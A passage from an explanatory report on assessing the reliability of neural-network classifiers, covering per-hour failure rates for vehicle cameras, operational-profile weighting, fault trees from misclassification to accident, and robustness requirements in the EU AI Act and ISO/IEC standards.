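Certification can also help while a system is running. Mangal and colleagues describe systems that try to certify each input as it arrives and decline to answer when they can't. If the system certifies an altered image at radius ε and the original is within ε of it, the original gets the same label, so the alteration hasn't changed the answer. The label may still be wrong, and the system needs something safe to do when it declines. With the certified networks available for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it could decline on more than half of its inputs.

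### From frames to failures per hour

A failure probability per input says little about risk until one knows how many inputs the system receives. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes 108,000 frames an hour. If the average failure probability is one in a million per frame, the expected number of failures is

108,000 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.11 an hour for each vehicle,

or one about every nine hours. A fleet of 10,000 vehicles, each driving for an hour a day, would have about 1,080 failures a day. The same multiplication makes rare outputs matter for a language model that answers billions of prompts.

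Zhao distinguishes systems that respond to separate demands, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, from those that run continuously, such as flight control. A failure probability per demand suits the first kind, and a failure rate per hour suits the second. If a manufacturer wants at most one camera failure per 10,000 hours, the failure probability per frame has to be below about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. By the rule of 3/n, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3.2 billion frames without a failure, or 30,000 hours of driving, if the frames were independent.

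Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so their failures are not independent. The expected number of failing frames stays the same, because expected values add whether or not events are related, but the failures tend to come in runs. The table compares independent failures with failures that always come in runs of 30 frames.

| | Independent failures | Runs of 30 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Failing frames per hour | 0.11 | 0.11 |
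| Separate episodes per hour | 0.11 | 0.0036 |
| Average time between episodes | 9 hours | 278 hours |
| Length of an episode | 1/30 of a second | 1 second |
| Episodes per hour after a majority vote over three frames | 0.0000003 | 0.0036 |

Majority voting can't correct failures that come in runs, just as it can't correct failures concentrated on a few inputs. A car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres during each one-second run.

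Runs of nearly identical frames also weaken the evidence from testing. Thirty such frames are closer to one trial than to thirty, so 3.2 billion frames recorded in runs of that length support a bound on the failure rate per frame about 30 times weaker than the same number of independent frames would. Counting episodes per hour of driving avoids this problem if the episodes are roughly independent.

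Misreading one frame doesn't necessarily cause an accident. A stop sign is usually in view for several seconds, so software that combines frames can ignore one bad reading. The kind of error also matters, since mistaking a red light for green is dangerous, while the reverse mostly causes delay. Gilmer and colleagues note that designers of self-driving cars have to cope with wrong readings anyway, because signs blow over or go missing, and some people wear shirts with road signs printed on them.

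### Weighting failures by how often inputs occur

The camera calculation started from an average failure probability, and that average depends on which scenes the camera sees. Software engineers call the probability distribution of inputs in use an operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine such a profile with local robustness to estimate λ, the probability that the next input is misclassified:

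1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same true label.
2. Estimate Opᵢ, the probability that an input in use falls in cell i.
3. Estimate λᵢ, the probability that the network misclassifies a random input from that cell, by direct sampling or multilevel splitting.
4. Add up the products: λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ.

Suppose 95% of a camera's frames show clear daylight and 5% show low sun, and the failure probability is one in a million in daylight and one in a thousand in low sun. The average failure probability λ is then about 51 in a million, nearly all of it from low sun. A test set with equal numbers of both scenes would give about 500 in a million.

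Zhao and colleagues tried the method on points in a square divided into 62,500 cells and on two image collections. For the images, they used a neural network to compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers, then examined only the most common cells.

| Data | Ordinary test error | Average over cells, unweighted | Weighted by the profile (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
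| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

In the square, failures cluster near the decision boundary, where inputs are also common, so weighting raises the estimate. For MNIST, weighting lowers the estimate by about two thirds. For CIFAR-10, λ is nearly three times the test error, so a developer who looked only at test error would expect far fewer failures.

The CIFAR-10 figure is not a forecast for a real camera, however. Zhao and colleagues set the size of the disturbance from the distance between images with different labels, which says how much noise leaves the true label alone and nothing about how much noise a sensor produces. They also assume that all disturbances within that distance are equally likely. Several other assumptions are hard to defend in practice:

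- The available data are a random sample of inputs in use. Developers often collect equal numbers of each class instead.
- Successive inputs are independent, which video frames are not.
- The network does better than random guessing in every cell. Where a cell contains no labelled data, the method takes the network's most common prediction as the true label, so a region where the network is usually wrong would look safe.
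- The estimates for different cells are independent of one another.

High-dimensional inputs also produce too many cells to examine them all. Zhao and colleagues suggest examining the most common cells, up to, say, 99% of use. If the rest count as certain failures, λ cannot fall below 1%. Giving them the average of the examined cells instead means assuming that rare scenes are no harder than common ones. Without that assumption, supporting a claim that λ is one in a million would require examining cells that cover all but a millionth of use.

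The profile can also guide the search for failures to fix. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that ordinary attack testing may waste effort on adversarial examples that are unrealistic or very rare in use. They propose searching for those that are relatively likely to occur. This makes sense for accidental failures but not for attacks, because an attacker can make a rare input common by submitting it repeatedly.

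### From misclassification to accident

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues extend this method from the network to the whole machine. Their main case is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipes. They list what could go wrong at each link between its parts and trace the consequences. For example, a misclassified object can lead to erratic navigation and then to an unsafe distance from the equipment. A fault tree combines such chains, using an "or" gate where any one fault is enough to cause the next event and an "and" gate where several must coincide.

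In the camera example with runs, suppose an accident requires a camera episode and a miss by a backup sensor, which misses once in 1,000 times. If the two are independent, the accident rate is 0.0036 × 0.001 an hour, or one accident in about 278,000 hours. If a tenth of the camera episodes happen in fog that also blinds the backup, the rate rises to one in about 2,750 hours. The camera's failure probability is the same in both cases, so measuring the network alone could not reveal the difference.

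Dong and colleagues recommend basing the target at the top of the tree on the past performance of human divers and remote operators, but note that this data may be lacking. They assess only the network's classifications, not other functions such as locating the vehicle and tracking objects. Their study therefore shows how the parts of a safety argument fit together but doesn't produce an accident rate. Zhao's 2025 guide still lists a rigorous method for this step as an open problem.

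A second case, a physical ground vehicle that recognises five traffic signs, shows why robustness can't be used as a measure of reliability. Adversarial training made the vehicle's recognition more robust but lowered its mean average precision, a detection score with a maximum of 1, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues conclude that a loss this large can make the vehicle less reliable. The same kind of training lowered the estimated probability of misclassification for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the underwater vehicle.

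### What EU law and the ISO/IEC standards ask for

The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction between accidental and deliberate disturbances. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and treats the two kinds of disturbance in separate paragraphs:

- **Errors and faults.** Paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. It allows developers to achieve this through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans.
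- **Adversarial examples.** Paragraph 5 requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers have to take measures against inputs designed to make the model err, as well as against tampering with training data.

Noise accuracy and failure probabilities are relevant evidence for paragraph 4, and robust accuracy is relevant evidence for paragraph 5. Siedel and colleagues consider adversarial robustness part of both the robustness and the cybersecurity requirements. The article requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it sets no radius, noise level or pass mark itself.

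These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and the later one is for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 15 doesn't govern the camera example directly.

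The ISO/IEC 24029 standards address robustness assessment for neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. According to *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, Part 1 uses the general definition of robustness for AI systems, the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, but focuses on changes in the input data. Part 2 deals with formal methods, which include the verifiers described earlier. Its 2022 draft ties robustness to a domain, a set of possible inputs described by attributes of the environment. A developer following the draft would have to say which conditions a proof covers before claiming the network is robust.

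Neither part specifies how robust a network must be. A German specification, DIN SPEC 92001-2, separates adversarial robustness from robustness to corrupted data, much as Article 15 separates attacks from faults. The international standards differ on whether robustness is part of reliability, as in the draft quality model for AI systems, ISO/IEC 25059, or reliability is part of robustness, as in ISO/IEC TR 24028.
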